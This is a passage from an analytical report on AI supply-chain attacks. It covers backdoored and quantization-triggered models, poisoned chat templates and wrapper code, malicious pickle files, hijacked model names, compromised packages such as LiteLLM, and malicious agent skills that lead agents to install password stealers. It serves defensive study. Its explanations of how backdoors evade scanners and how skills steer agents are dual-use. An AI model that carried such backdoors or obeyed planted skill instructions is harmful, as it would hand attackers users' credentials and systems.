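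How well this carries over seems to depend on how the attacker planted the backdoor. The TrojAI evaluators trained probes on their own backdoored language models, this time with examples of the trigger. The probes' best AUC averaged 0.998 when the malicious response had come straight after the trigger in training, but 0.865 when it had appeared at a random later point. A probe with an AUC of 0.865 would raise many false alarms in a busy assistant, since nearly all its messages are innocent.

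When many systems share a model file, as the twelve national assistants do, one successful scan protects them all. But according to Reese and colleagues, completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem, so a company that finds one would do better to replace the model than to trust a cleaned copy.

### Backdoors that are provably hard to find

Attackers respond to each new detection method by designing attacks that evade it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some models can contain backdoors that no efficient method can detect.

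"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if, without the key, no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This definition has a weaker and a stronger version, depending on what the tester can see.

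In the weaker version, the tester can submit applications and read the decisions but cannot look inside the model. The firm hides a digital signature in the small details of an application, and an added part of the model reverses the decision when the signature is valid. A tester would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the clean and altered models differ. The method works for any classifier, but the guarantee does not cover a tester who can open the model and examine the added part.

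In the stronger version, the tester has everything, including the weights and the training data. The proofs for this version cover only two simple types of model, those that use a technique called random Fourier features and neural networks with a single hidden layer. The attacker runs the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers that the method starts from. Any test that could detect the tampering could also be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. For random Fourier features, the problem involves lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. For the neural networks, it is finding a hidden group of nodes that are all connected to one another in a large random graph.

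Neither result covers the full weights of a large language model. Both are compatible with Microsoft's results, since the scanner looks for traces that ordinary fine-tuning happens to leave, and a cryptographic backdoor need not leave them. The theorem rules out a general way to certify that a model has no backdoor. A clean scan lowers the probability of a backdoor, but Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume the risk remains.

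The result also means that auditing a training run by replaying it step by step, as Open-1B allows, would not expose an attacker who chose the starting numbers maliciously and then followed the recipe honestly. To rule this out, the auditors would have to supply the random numbers themselves or make the developer prove where they came from.

Goldwasser and colleagues also considered disabling a backdoor without finding it. They showed that the signature-based kind can be made to persist through further training, so further training does not reliably help. Adding random noise to each input can help if the defender knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to inputs are, but an attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare larger changes.

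### Templates and wrapper code

A model with clean weights can still give its users tampered answers. A language model processes a conversation as a single string of text. The chat template, a short program that usually comes with the weights, builds that string and marks where each speaker's turn begins. An attacker who alters the template can insert an extra instruction into the conversation before the model processes it. In 2025 the company Pillar Security described such an attack on GGUF files, which can hold the template and the weights together. Scanning the weights would not detect this attack, because it leaves them unchanged.

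Wrapper code builds the prompt, calls the model and formats the answer, using settings from a separate metadata file. Developers often copy both from a public demonstration and adapt them. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) studies an attack in which a malicious developer takes a genuine model, changes only the wrapper and the metadata, and uploads the bundle for others to reuse. The attacker does not alter the weights or break into anyone's servers.

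The attack is "conjunctive" because neither file triggers it alone. The wrapper contains a hidden marker, and the metadata contains two hashes, which look like meaningless strings to someone who reads only the metadata. When the application runs, the wrapper uses a secret key to check the marker against one hash, and checks its own text against the other. If both match, it changes the model's answer before the user receives it. Otherwise the answer goes through unchanged, so any substantive edit to the wrapper disables the attack.

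Arif and colleagues tried this with fifteen language and vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they reached through their providers' interfaces. The wrapper added a banner to the answer as a harmless stand-in for an attack. The two checks worked every time. The banner appeared in 90% to 100% of final answers, depending on the model, and in 66% to 82% after the researchers applied one of four defences. They also put a demonstration on Hugging Face, where it set off no security warning.

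Subtler changes to the answer were less reliable. The wrapper could always add a disclaimer or emphasise part of the text, but it reordered recommendations in only 17% of answers and sources in 0.5%, mostly because few answers contained a suitable list.

The reported figures may overstate how well the four defences block the attack. One defence, signing the model but not the wrapper or the metadata, should have no effect on this attack, yet the reported success rate fell by 12 to 24 percentage points when it was used. The researchers attribute success rates below 100% to formatting, parsing and filtering, which may also explain part of the apparent effect of the other defences.

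The secret key is not in the published files, so someone has to supply it when the application runs, for instance as a setting on the server. An attacker who hosts the application can do this easily. A company that downloads the bundle and runs it on its own machines would not have the key, and Arif and colleagues do not explain how it would get there without a further compromise or an unwitting employee. A simpler version without a key would not have this problem but would be easier to spot.

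Even the version with a key is less hidden than a backdoor in the weights. Hashes can conceal the condition that activates the code, but the wrapper must still contain a branch that rewrites the answer, and a careful reader could question it. In practice, few people read these files closely. Signing the complete bundle, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks later changes but not tampering by the signer.

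### Files that run code when a program opens them

An attacker can use a model file to take control of the server without changing the model's answers. Many models are still saved in pickle, Python's traditional format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can call almost any function available to Python, with whatever inputs the file specifies. Normally these calls recreate the model's tables of numbers, but a malicious file can call a function that runs a command on the computer. The command runs while the file is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question, and has all the permissions of the program that opened the file.

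Weights-only formats remove this ability. The best known is safetensors, from Hugging Face. Its files begin with each table's name, dimensions and starting position, followed by the numbers themselves. A program reading the file only has to copy the numbers into memory, and the format includes no instructions to call functions. PyTorch, the library that most developers use to train and run models, still reads pickle files, but since version 2.6, released in January 2025, it rejects by default any instruction outside a short approved list.

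These measures leave several gaps:

- A safetensors file preserves a backdoor in the weights perfectly, because the backdoor is made of numbers like everything else.
- Some models need custom Python code from the same repository. If the engineers allow the loading library to run it, the attacker can put the malicious program there instead.
- The program that reads a file can contain mistakes. In April 2025, PyTorch's maintainers disclosed that a crafted file could run code in older versions even with the restricted mode switched on.
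- Many models have not moved. Kellas and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, found that 44.9% of popular models on Hugging Face still used pickle, and that restrictive loaders could not open 15% of those.

A company that needs one of these older models can load it once on an isolated machine that holds no credentials, convert it to safetensors and copy only the converted file to its servers. This stops code hidden in the pickle file from reaching production, but the converted file will still contain any backdoor in the weights.

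### How the nullifAI models passed the scanner

Hugging Face scans uploaded files and labels the ones that look dangerous. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models that had passed these scans, and named the technique nullifAI. Both files contained a program that would connect the victim's computer to an outside address and let whoever was at that address control the computer.

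The malicious files got past the scanning tool, Picklescan, in two ways. The uploader had compressed them in a format that PyTorch does not normally use and Picklescan did not handle. The pickle data was also broken partway through, and Picklescan, which was designed for valid files, failed to report the danger. Python carries out pickle instructions in order as it reads them. The malicious instructions came first, so they had already run by the time Python reached the damage and stopped with an error.

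Hugging Face removed the models within a day of the report, and Picklescan's maintainers changed the tool so that it also examines broken files. ReversingLabs thought the models looked more like a trial of the technique than an active campaign, and PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them because of their unusual compression. The case still exposed two general weaknesses. A scanner and a loading program may interpret the same file differently, and an attacker needs only one file that the scanner passes and the loader runs. Picklescan also relied on a list of dangerous functions, which cannot include those that nobody has yet thought to abuse. Newer versions of PyTorch avoid this second problem by refusing anything not on their approved list.

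### Getting the wrong model

All these attacks require someone to download the tampered copy. A model's address on Hugging Face consists of an account name and a model name, and people tend to trust an address that looks familiar.

In 2023 the company Mithril Security showed how easy it is to imitate a model publisher. Its researchers took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon. They then uploaded it under the account name "EleuterAI", which omits the "h". The altered model's accuracy on a standard benchmark differed from the original's by only 0.1 percentage points, so an engineer who misread the name would not have detected the tampering by running that benchmark.

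A correct address can also lead to the wrong model. If a developer deletes an account, someone else may be able to register the abandoned name and upload a new model at the old address. If a developer instead transfers a model to another account, the hub redirects the old address to the new one, but the redirect can end if a stranger registers the old account name. Every script and tutorial that uses the old address then points to the stranger's file.

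In a 2025 test, researchers at Unit 42, the threat-research group at the security company Palo Alto Networks, registered abandoned names that the model catalogues of Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry still listed. Under those names, they uploaded model files designed to give them access to any computer that loaded the files. They then deployed the models through both services and gained access to the machines the services had set up to run them. Google has since begun checking its catalogue daily for models whose original accounts have disappeared.

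Engineers can protect themselves by recording the hash that identifies a model's exact version on the hub and requesting that version instead of whatever is currently at the address. A new owner of the account cannot produce different files with the same hash, so the download fails instead of delivering a substitute. A company that keeps a private copy of the chosen version no longer depends on the account. Neither precaution helps if the engineers originally chose a tampered model from a lookalike account whose name is missing a letter, because they will keep using that model.

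## Compromised software packages and agent add-ons

Choosing an exact version of a model does not protect the packages that load it, call it and connect it to other systems. Malicious code in one of those packages can read files, copy passwords and contact an attacker's server as soon as it runs, while a backdoor in the weights needs a trigger. Real examples of these attacks are also easier to find than real examples of poisoned training data. Between March and May 2026, attackers put malicious versions of at least three well-known AI packages on PyPI.

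### How a trusted package comes to carry hostile code

A registry accepts a new version of a package from anyone who holds a valid publishing credential for it. An attacker who steals that credential can release malicious code under the package's real name, and every system that requests the latest version will install it. This happened to LiteLLM in March 2026.

An attacker can also get a project's own release pipeline to publish malicious code. In December 2024, an attacker did this to Ultralytics, a popular image recognition library, by proposing a change from a branch with a command hidden in its name. The project's automation ran the command, which let the attacker tamper with files the pipeline used for building. The pipeline then published two versions containing a cryptocurrency miner. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have revealed the miner, because it was added only during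 the build.

An attacker can publish a malicious package under a lookalike name without access to the real project. In January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot was in the news, someone uploaded packages called "deepseeek" and "deepseekai" to PyPI. Both copied the user's environment variables, where programs often keep their keys. The security company Positive Technologies reported the packages, and PyPI removed them after 222 downloads. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes such new packages as the usual form of malware on the registry, which receives 700 to 800 new projects a day. These packages depend on someone installing them by mistake, so they tend to affect far fewer people than a malicious update to a widely used package.

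Attackers can also upload a malicious package under the exact name of a real one, but to a different download site. In 2022, the Linux version of PyTorch's daily "nightly" test release needed a small package called torchtriton, which PyTorch kept on its own download site. Nobody had registered that name on PyPI until late December, when an outsider used it to upload a malicious package. Installers that checked both sites preferred the PyPI copy, so people who installed a Linux nightly between 25 and 30 December could receive a program that collected their login keys and up to a thousand files from their home directory. PyTorch's maintainers renamed the dependency and registered a placeholder on PyPI. The regular releases were unaffected because they did not use the package.

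AI coding tools have given attackers another kind of name to exploit, because language models sometimes import packages that do not exist, and an attacker who notices can register the name. For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code and checked every package they mentioned. Of 2.23 million mentions, 19.7% referred to packages that did not exist. The average rate was about 5% for commercial models and 22% for open ones. When the researchers reran prompts that had produced invented names, 43% of the names appeared in all ten reruns and 39% appeared in none. An attacker needs only the names that recur, and can find them by giving the same model the same prompts.

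The models in that test are now old, and current models may have quite different rates. There is some evidence that people install packages whose names models made up. Bar Lanyado, a researcher at Lasso Security, noticed that models kept recommending a nonexistent package called "huggingface-cli", so he uploaded an empty package under that name. It was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, though some of those downloads will have come from programs that copy everything on the registry. Lanyado also found the instruction to install it in a public project from Alibaba.

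### LiteLLM and the keys it holds

LiteLLM is a Python library and gateway program that gives an application a single way to call models from many companies. An application that uses OpenAI for some jobs and Anthropic for others would otherwise need separate code for each. LiteLLM sends each request to the right provider, spreads the load and keeps a log. To do this it needs a key for every provider, and it often runs on a server that also holds cloud credentials and database passwords. Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* puts LiteLLM's downloads at 3.4 million a day.

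The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Thousands of projects run Trivy automatically whenever they build a new version. A scanner has to read nearly everything on the machine it checks, including settings and secrets, so an attacker who compromises one is well placed to steal them.

In late February 2026, an attacker exploited a misconfigured workflow in Trivy's build process and stole the access token of an automated account. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but it did not replace them all at once and later acknowledged that attackers may have seen some of the new ones. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used credentials that still worked to publish a malicious version of Trivy. According to Trend Micro, the group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels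 on the add-on that runs Trivy in GitHub's build service. Projects that used one of those labels to request an older version then received the attackers' code. The code copied secrets from the build machine before running the genuine scan, so the results looked normal.

LiteLLM's release pipeline ran the security scanner Trivy. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, describe three weaknesses that together exposed the publishing credential. First, the pipeline did not specify an exact version of Trivy. Second, all of its steps, from testing to publishing, shared one environment. Third, that environment permanently held long-lived tokens for PyPI and other registries, which any step could read. The scan needed none of these tokens. If it had run in a separate environment without them, the compromised scanner would still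 have run, but it would have found no PyPI token to steal.

### Two malicious versions in thirteen minutes

The attackers took the token from LiteLLM's pipeline and uploaded files directly to PyPI, so LiteLLM's GitHub repository never contained a matching release. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, with malicious code hidden in the gateway part of the package. Applications that installed LiteLLM but never loaded the gateway did not run that code.

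Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52 and removed that limit. It added a small file of a type that Python reads every time it starts, whatever program is running. Once the package was installed, the next Python program to start on that machine would set off the malware.

Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) sets out what the code then did:

1. It collected environment variables, login keys for other machines, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the history of typed commands.
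2. It encrypted the collection and sent it to an address that resembled LiteLLM's own.
3. It installed a second program that regularly contacted the attackers for further software to run.
4. If it found a usable credential for Kubernetes, a system that manages programs across a group of servers, it tried to install itself on those servers too.

Removing the package does not undo the theft. Anyone who ran either version should assume that it exposed every credential it could reach, and should replace them all, according to the official advisory, which Schaumann (2026) forwarded to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*.

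A programming mistake exposed the attack. The malware's first action was to start another copy of Python. Because the added file ran whenever Python started, each new copy launched the malware again, which started another. Callum McMahon, an engineer at FutureSearch, had the AI code editor Cursor open that morning. Cursor started an add-on that depended on LiteLLM and downloaded version 1.82.8 at 10:58, six minutes after its release. By 11:09 the laptop was running about 11,000 processes, and McMahon had to force it off.

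FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) includes McMahon's full conversation with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during the investigation. The agent first concluded that the strange processes were harmless and probably its own. McMahon kept questioning it, and at 11:40 the agent found the malicious file. Eighteen minutes later, McMahon confirmed that PyPI was still serving the file and emailed the registry's security team.

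Trend Micro thinks the theft might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks if runaway processes had not crashed a laptop. The attackers' first version, 1.82.7, supports this view because it lacked the file that caused those processes. It had been available for over an hour when McMahon reported the newer version, and FutureSearch did not add it to its warning until 12:30.

### How long the versions were available

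Published accounts of the exposure range from 40 minutes to three hours.

| Account | Time available | Quarantine (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | About 40 minutes | About 11:20 |
| FutureSearch, the day after | 46 minutes | 11:25 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | About 13:11 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

The shortest figure, from LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), and the next shortest, from FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, are both almost certainly wrong, because FutureSearch's own engineer downloaded the malicious version from PyPI at 11:58, more than half an hour after the supposed quarantine. PyPI's figure is consistent with that download. PyPI puts the first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. Counting from 10:39, that is 11:58, the minute McMahon's email went out. PyPI also operates the quarantine, so it is in the best position to know when it began.

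Download counts support the same conclusion. PyPI recorded over 119,000 downloads of the bad versions, while FutureSearch found about 47,000 in the registry's logs for its 46-minute window. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives only an approximate quarantine time, so its three hours may be PyPI's figure rounded. The origin of the 11:25 time remains unexplained. A company that checked its logs for only the first 40 minutes would have missed nearly two hours of possible infections. LiteLLM's instructions avoid this problem by covering every installation up to 16:00, when the bad versions were no longer in the registry.

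### The campaign around LiteLLM

LiteLLM was one stop in a longer series of attacks. The table puts together the accounts of Datadog, Trend Micro and PyPI.

| Date in 2026 | Target | How the attackers got in | What they gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late February | Trivy's build process | A misconfigured workflow | The token of an automated account |
| 19 March | Trivy and its build add-ons | Credentials that still worked after the February theft | Secrets from projects that ran Trivy |
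| 20–22 March | 47 packages on npm, the registry for JavaScript | npm tokens from compromised machines | More npm tokens |
| 23 March | Build add-ons and editor extensions from Checkmarx, another security company | Stolen Checkmarx credentials | More secrets from build machines |
| 24 March | LiteLLM | A PyPI token exposed through Trivy | Credentials from machines that ran the bad versions |
| 27 March | Telnyx, a package for telephone services | A PyPI token exposed through Trivy | Credentials from a further set of users |

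On npm, the attackers automated the process with a worm, a program that spreads itself. It took the npm tokens from an infected machine, looked up which packages each token could publish, and released a new version of each one containing a copy of itself. It kept each package's original description so that nothing looked different. Trend Micro reports that the worm compromised 28 packages from one publisher in under a minute, much faster than any person could revoke a token.

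In the first steps shown in the table, each theft unlocked the next target. Datadog says only that each stage of the campaign reused access or methods from an earlier one. PyPI traces both the LiteLLM and Telnyx compromises back to Trivy, so the campaign as a whole looks more like several branches from Trivy than a single chain. If so, LiteLLM would probably have been safe if it had replaced its publishing token after the news about Trivy on 19 March, whatever happened at Checkmarx in the meantime.

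Trend Micro found no sign that the group had singled out AI infrastructure. It regards LiteLLM as a valuable victim that happened to run the compromised scanner.

### The self-spreading campaign of May 2026

The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign, named after an earlier npm worm, reached AI packages more directly. In late April its malware was in PyTorch Lightning, a library for training models, for 42 minutes, according to The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026). On 11 May the security company Aikido discovered a much larger wave, with malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One of the PyPI packages was mistralai, Mistral AI's official Python package for calling its models.

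LiteLLM can also call Mistral's models, but LiteLLM (2026) reported that the attack had not affected it. The malware ran only when a program loaded Mistral's package, mistralai, which LiteLLM does not use. LiteLLM instead sends requests to Mistral's servers over the web with a general-purpose library, as it does for other providers.

A package compromise therefore spreads through installed code, and being a provider's customer does not by itself expose a company. Two Mistral customers may face quite different risks on the same day, depending on how their engineers wrote the connection. Engineers who write it themselves have to keep up with every change the provider makes, but they rely on one fewer publisher whose stolen token can harm them. Their code does not protect the rest of the machine. A developer who used LiteLLM but had also installed the bad version of mistralai for another purpose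 would still have been exposed, and so would LiteLLM's keys.

### Skills and tool servers

Agents also depend on skills and tool servers. A skill is a bundle of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. A tool server is a program that gives an agent extra functions, such as searching a database or sending email, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers share both through public registries, much as they share packages.

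Three features make agent add-ons riskier than ordinary packages. First, an agent may select and run an add-on in the middle of a task, without an engineer checking its name or publisher. Second, the add-on has whatever access the agent has, which for an agent that manages bookings may include the customer database, the company's email and its cloud account. Third, a skill can do harm without containing any malicious code, since its written instructions may be enough to make the agent download and run something from elsewhere. A scanner that looks for dangerous functions, as Picklescan does in model files, would not detect those instructions.

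The best-known case concerns ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the agent OpenClaw. Early in 2026, Koi Security audited all 2,857 skills then on the registry and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. It traced 335 of them to one operation, which it named ClawHavoc. According to Koi, the skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency price trackers or YouTube video summarisers, and their documentation listed a "prerequisite" for the user to install first. On Apple computers, the prerequisite was a well-known program for stealing passwords.

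The Next Web stresses that a malicious skill can run without any human clicking on a link. This is true in principle, but most of the ClawHavoc skills did ask for this sort of human help. An agent with permission to run commands could have followed the installation instructions by itself, while a more restricted one would have had to pass them on to its user. The same article reports a Snyk study that found security flaws in 36% of skills. Security flaws are a broader category than malware and include honest mistakes, so this figure can't be added to Koi's or compared with it.

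A harmless add-on can also install a compromised dependency. FutureSearch's *How a Poisoned litellm Package Compromised an MCP Server in Cursor* describes how this happened on McMahon's laptop. The add-on was FutureSearch's own tool server for Cursor, an old one that the company had mostly stopped using. It depended on LiteLLM without naming a version. Each time Cursor started the server, a helper program downloaded the server's dependencies, which on 24 March included the newest, compromised version of LiteLLM. McMahon's main project on the same laptop was restricted to an older version and remained clean. The attack did not involve tricking a language model. FutureSearch has since moved the server to a remote machine that it controls, where a bad dependency can no longer read its users' files.

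Agents also install ordinary packages as they work. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) reports estimates from Bloom Security, a company that monitors agents, that they install about 70 packages a month on a typical work computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting dependencies. The estimates draw on data from dozens of organisations, but the company has an interest in the problem and its customers may not be typical. Still, hardly anyone will look at 350 packages a month, though a person could plausibly check ten. Letting agents install packages also makes invented names more dangerous, because an agent may make up a package name and install it within the same task.

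### What signed publishing would have caught

After March, PyPI advised maintainers to adopt trusted publishing, which removes the need for a stored token. A maintainer tells the registry which repository and workflow may publish the package. When that workflow runs, the build service issues a signed identity token, which the registry exchanges for publishing permission that expires within minutes. The release can then carry signed provenance, which npm adds automatically, according to *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) from GitHub, which owns npm.

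FutureSearch states that trusted publishing would have prevented the LiteLLM attack. There is a good case for this, because the compromised scanner would have found no long-lived PyPI token to steal, and the attackers could not have uploaded anything from their own computers. PyPI is more cautious, noting that a stolen short-lived token is useful only if the thief acts at once, and that users can notice when a release lacks its usual provenance.

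The more cautious claim is more accurate, for two reasons. Missing provenance blocks a release only if someone checks for it and rejects the release, and the automated installations that fetched 1.82.8 within minutes did not check. The protection also fails if an old token still works. Ultralytics had moved to trusted publishing before its compromise in 2024, but it had never cancelled an earlier PyPI token, and the attacker used that token to publish two more malicious versions.

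More seriously, LiteLLM's scanner ran in the same environment as the publishing step. Code hidden in the scanner could have waited for the short-lived token and used it immediately, or altered the package just before the pipeline signed it. In May, attackers did something very similar to TanStack, a family of packages for building websites. They planted malicious files in a store of reusable components used by the project's release workflow. When a maintainer approved an unrelated, legitimate change, the workflow loaded those files, and their code read the identity token from the build machine's memory. The malicious packages therefore had accurate provenance.

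Malware has carried valid provenance several times since. On 1 June 2026 an attacker with a Red Hat maintainer's account published more than 30 of the company's npm packages with a worm inside. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* (2026) explains that the attacker created temporary branches, put a counterfeit release workflow on them and published from there, without touching the protected main branch. npm accepted the result. A rule that allowed releases only from the main branch would have blocked this route. In September, *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reported another compromised package with valid provenance. LiteLLM began using trusted publishing after March, yet in October its own pipeline built, signed and published a malicious release.

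Signed publishing also depends on the registry identifying the right repository, and until October 2026 npm did not always do so. Bloom found that npm recorded a trusted repository by its name rather than by the permanent number GitHub assigns it. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, an attacker could register the old name, add a workflow with the expected filename and receive permission to publish the package. Abandoned account names on model hubs create the same weakness, but here the attacker could also obtain a valid signature, with provenance pointing to the attacker's repository as if it were the maintainer's.

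Bloom tested the attack end to end on its own package and counted more than 1,500 other vulnerable packages, which together had over a million downloads a month. The count excluded packages from heavily used repositories whose names GitHub permanently retires. The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reports that the flaw affected only packages whose maintainers had set up the safer method but had not yet published a version from the trusted repository, because npm started checking the permanent number after the first successful release.

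GitHub already knew of this weakness. In April, GitHub (2026) had announced that it would add permanent numbers to the tokens that build workflows use to log in to cloud services, so that a new owner of a recycled name could not pass as the old one. Bloom reported the npm version of the problem on 6 June, and GitHub announced its fix on 2 October. An unused publishing arrangement now expires after 48 hours, and the first successful release ties it to the repository's permanent number. According to Zorz, Bloom's researcher Golan Myers said that nobody knows whether an attacker had used the flaw before then.

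## How far one compromise reaches

An attacker who took over one of those 1,500 npm packages could have reached other systems by two routes. Every system that installed the package would have run the attacker's code. Any of those systems might also have held a credential for another system, even one that didn't use the package. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction for critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. It uses "common-mode risk" for an upstream compromise that exposes otherwise independent organisations, and "cross-system cascade risk" for a local failure that spreads through technical or organisational links.

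### One component in a hundred systems

Suppose a hundred companies each run an assistant that relies on a component with a 1% chance of compromise per year. If every company uses a different component and the compromises are independent, the expected number of affected assistants is 100 × 1%, or one a year. If all hundred use the same component, the expected number is still one a year, but in any given year there is a 99% chance that no assistants are affected and a 1% chance that all of them are.

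| | 100 separate components | One shared component |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of assistants affected per year | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a year with none | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of 10 or more in a year | About 1 in 13 million | 1% |
| Chance of all 100 in a year | 1 in 10²⁰⁰ | 1% |

The third row comes from counting combinations. There are about 17 trillion ways to pick ten assistants out of a hundred. The chance that attackers compromise one particular set of ten and leave the other ninety alone is 0.01¹⁰ × 0.99⁹⁰, or about 4 in 10²¹. Multiplying the two gives 7 in 100 million, and adding the smaller chances of eleven or more brings the total to 7.6 in 100 million.

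A shared component has a 90% chance of going ten years without an incident, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the component is safe. When components are separate, somebody has an incident in most years, and everyone else can learn from it.

Most real systems share some components and not others. Reliability engineers encountered this problem in nuclear plants with several identical backup pumps, and they use a "beta factor" for the proportion of failures that hit every copy at once. If the beta factor is 10%, each assistant has a 0.9% chance a year of being compromised independently, and there is a 0.1% chance that all hundred are compromised together. The expected number of compromised assistants is still about one a year, but the chance of ten or more is about 0.1%. That is a tenth of the chance if the assistants shared everything, but more than ten thousand times the chance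 if they shared nothing. Even a small amount of sharing therefore accounts for nearly all the risk of a mass failure.

The calculation assumes that shared and separate components are equally easy to compromise. A popular package attracts more attackers, but it may also have more people watching it. Separate components are also rarer than they look, since a hundred suppliers may all check their releases with the same security scanner.

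A third assumption is too pessimistic, because not everyone who shares a component receives the bad version. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations during the March attack fetched the latest version instead of one chosen earlier. The estimate is rough, because it compares downloads of the bad versions with the package's average weekly traffic. FutureSearch found that 2,054 of the 2,337 packages that depend directly on LiteLLM, or 88%, allowed the bad versions.

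A package's author declares a range of acceptable versions for each dependency, while an application's developer can keep a lock file, which records the exact versions to install. FutureSearch points out that a library's lock file protects the people who build the library but not those who install it. Suppose a hundred companies each run an assistant that depends on the same package, and the package has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. If only 45 of them fetch the latest version, a compromise hits 45 assistants at once instead of 100, but the chance of a compromise that year is still 1%.

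### One system that opens others

The second route starts with a single compromised system. Let R be the average number of further systems that each compromised system opens. The first one opens R others on average, those open R² between them, the next round adds R³, and so on. The expected total, including the first system, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + …

When R is below 1, each round of compromises is expected to be smaller than the one before, and the expected total approaches 1/(1−R) systems. That total is 2 at R = 0.5 and 10 at R = 0.9. A small change in R affects the total most when R is close to 1. Lowering R from 0.9 to 0.5 removes less than half of the openings between systems but cuts the expected total by four-fifths.

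When R is above 1, each round is larger on average than the last. At R = 2, the expected total after ten further rounds is 2,047 systems. An attack can still stop early if the first few systems hold nothing useful. If the number of systems that each one opens varies randomly around an average of 2 (following a Poisson distribution, the usual model for such counts), about one attack in five stops by itself.

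The formula treats all systems alike, assumes that the attacker never runs out of new ones, and ignores any response by defenders. In a company with a hundred systems, growth must slow as the attacker keeps reaching systems already under attack. Defenders also lower R over time by revoking credentials, although the npm worm that compromised 28 packages in under a minute spread too fast for anyone to do so.

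Because R is an average, it can also be low when a few machines are very dangerous. Suppose that 99 of every 100 machines give an attacker access to no others, while the hundredth gives access to 50. R is 0.5 and the expected number of compromised machines is about 2, but 99% of attacks stop at the first machine, and the rest reach at least 51.

A compromise of a machine that can publish software can spread through both stolen credentials and shared components. An attacker who steals a publishing token can release a bad version of a package, and everyone who installs that version receives the bad component. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of compromised machines hold a token for a package with 1,000 users, and that 5% of those users install the bad version before the registry removes it. Then R, the average number of new machines compromised through each compromised machine, is 0.01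 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 0.5, and the attack tends to die out. If the registry takes longer and 20% of the users install the bad version, R is 2 and the attack tends to grow, even though the attacker's skill and the share of machines holding tokens are unchanged.

The March campaign spread in this way, and data from it give some idea of how common useful tokens are. *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026), by the threat-intelligence company SOCRadar, covers records of 2,188 organisations whose files the attackers appear to have captured. The records included tokens for Docker, which developers use to distribute container images, for 55 organisations (2.5%) and an older type of GitHub token for 184 (8.4%). Not all of these tokens would have allowed publishing, and some belonged to organisations whose software hardly anyone else uses.

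### What a derived model inherits

Models can share a common cause of compromise because developers usually adapt a published base model instead of training one from scratch. Anything an attacker planted in the base model may carry over to the adapted models.

| Derived model | How a developer makes it | What happens to a backdoor in the base |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | Trains the base's weights further | Often survives, though some training weakens it |
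| Adapter | Adds a small set of new weights and leaves the base unchanged | Stays in the base's weights, though the adapter may mask it |
| Merged | Combines the weights of several related models | Depends on whether the other models also have it |
| Quantized | Rounds the weights to lower precision | Usually survives |
| Distilled | Trains a "student" model on a "teacher" model's answers | Passes on if the answers reveal it, and sometimes even if they do not |

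Fine-tuning gives mixed results, as clean preference training did with backdoors planted through poisoned data.

Merging models can dilute a backdoor. If a developer averages a tampered fine-tuned model with a clean one from the same base, each weight keeps only half of the attacker's change. *Here's a Free Lunch* (Arora and colleagues, 2024) found that merging a backdoored model with others of the same design cut the success of attacks by about 75% on average. But *BadMerging* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker who expects a merge can design a backdoor that survives it, even when supplying only one of the models. Averaging protects much less when the backdoor is in the shared base, because every model in the merge may then carry it.

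Quantization can create bad behaviour that the original model did not show. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack based on rounding. If weights of 0.26 and 0.34 both round to 0.3, an attacker can move a weight anywhere between them without changing the quantized copy. The attacker first trains a malicious model and works out how far each weight can move before it rounds differently. The attacker then trains the malicious behaviour away while keeping each weight within its limits. The published full-precision model behaves well in tests, but anyone who quantizes it with the method the attacker expected gets the malicious version. A company that runs a quantized copy therefore has to test that copy.

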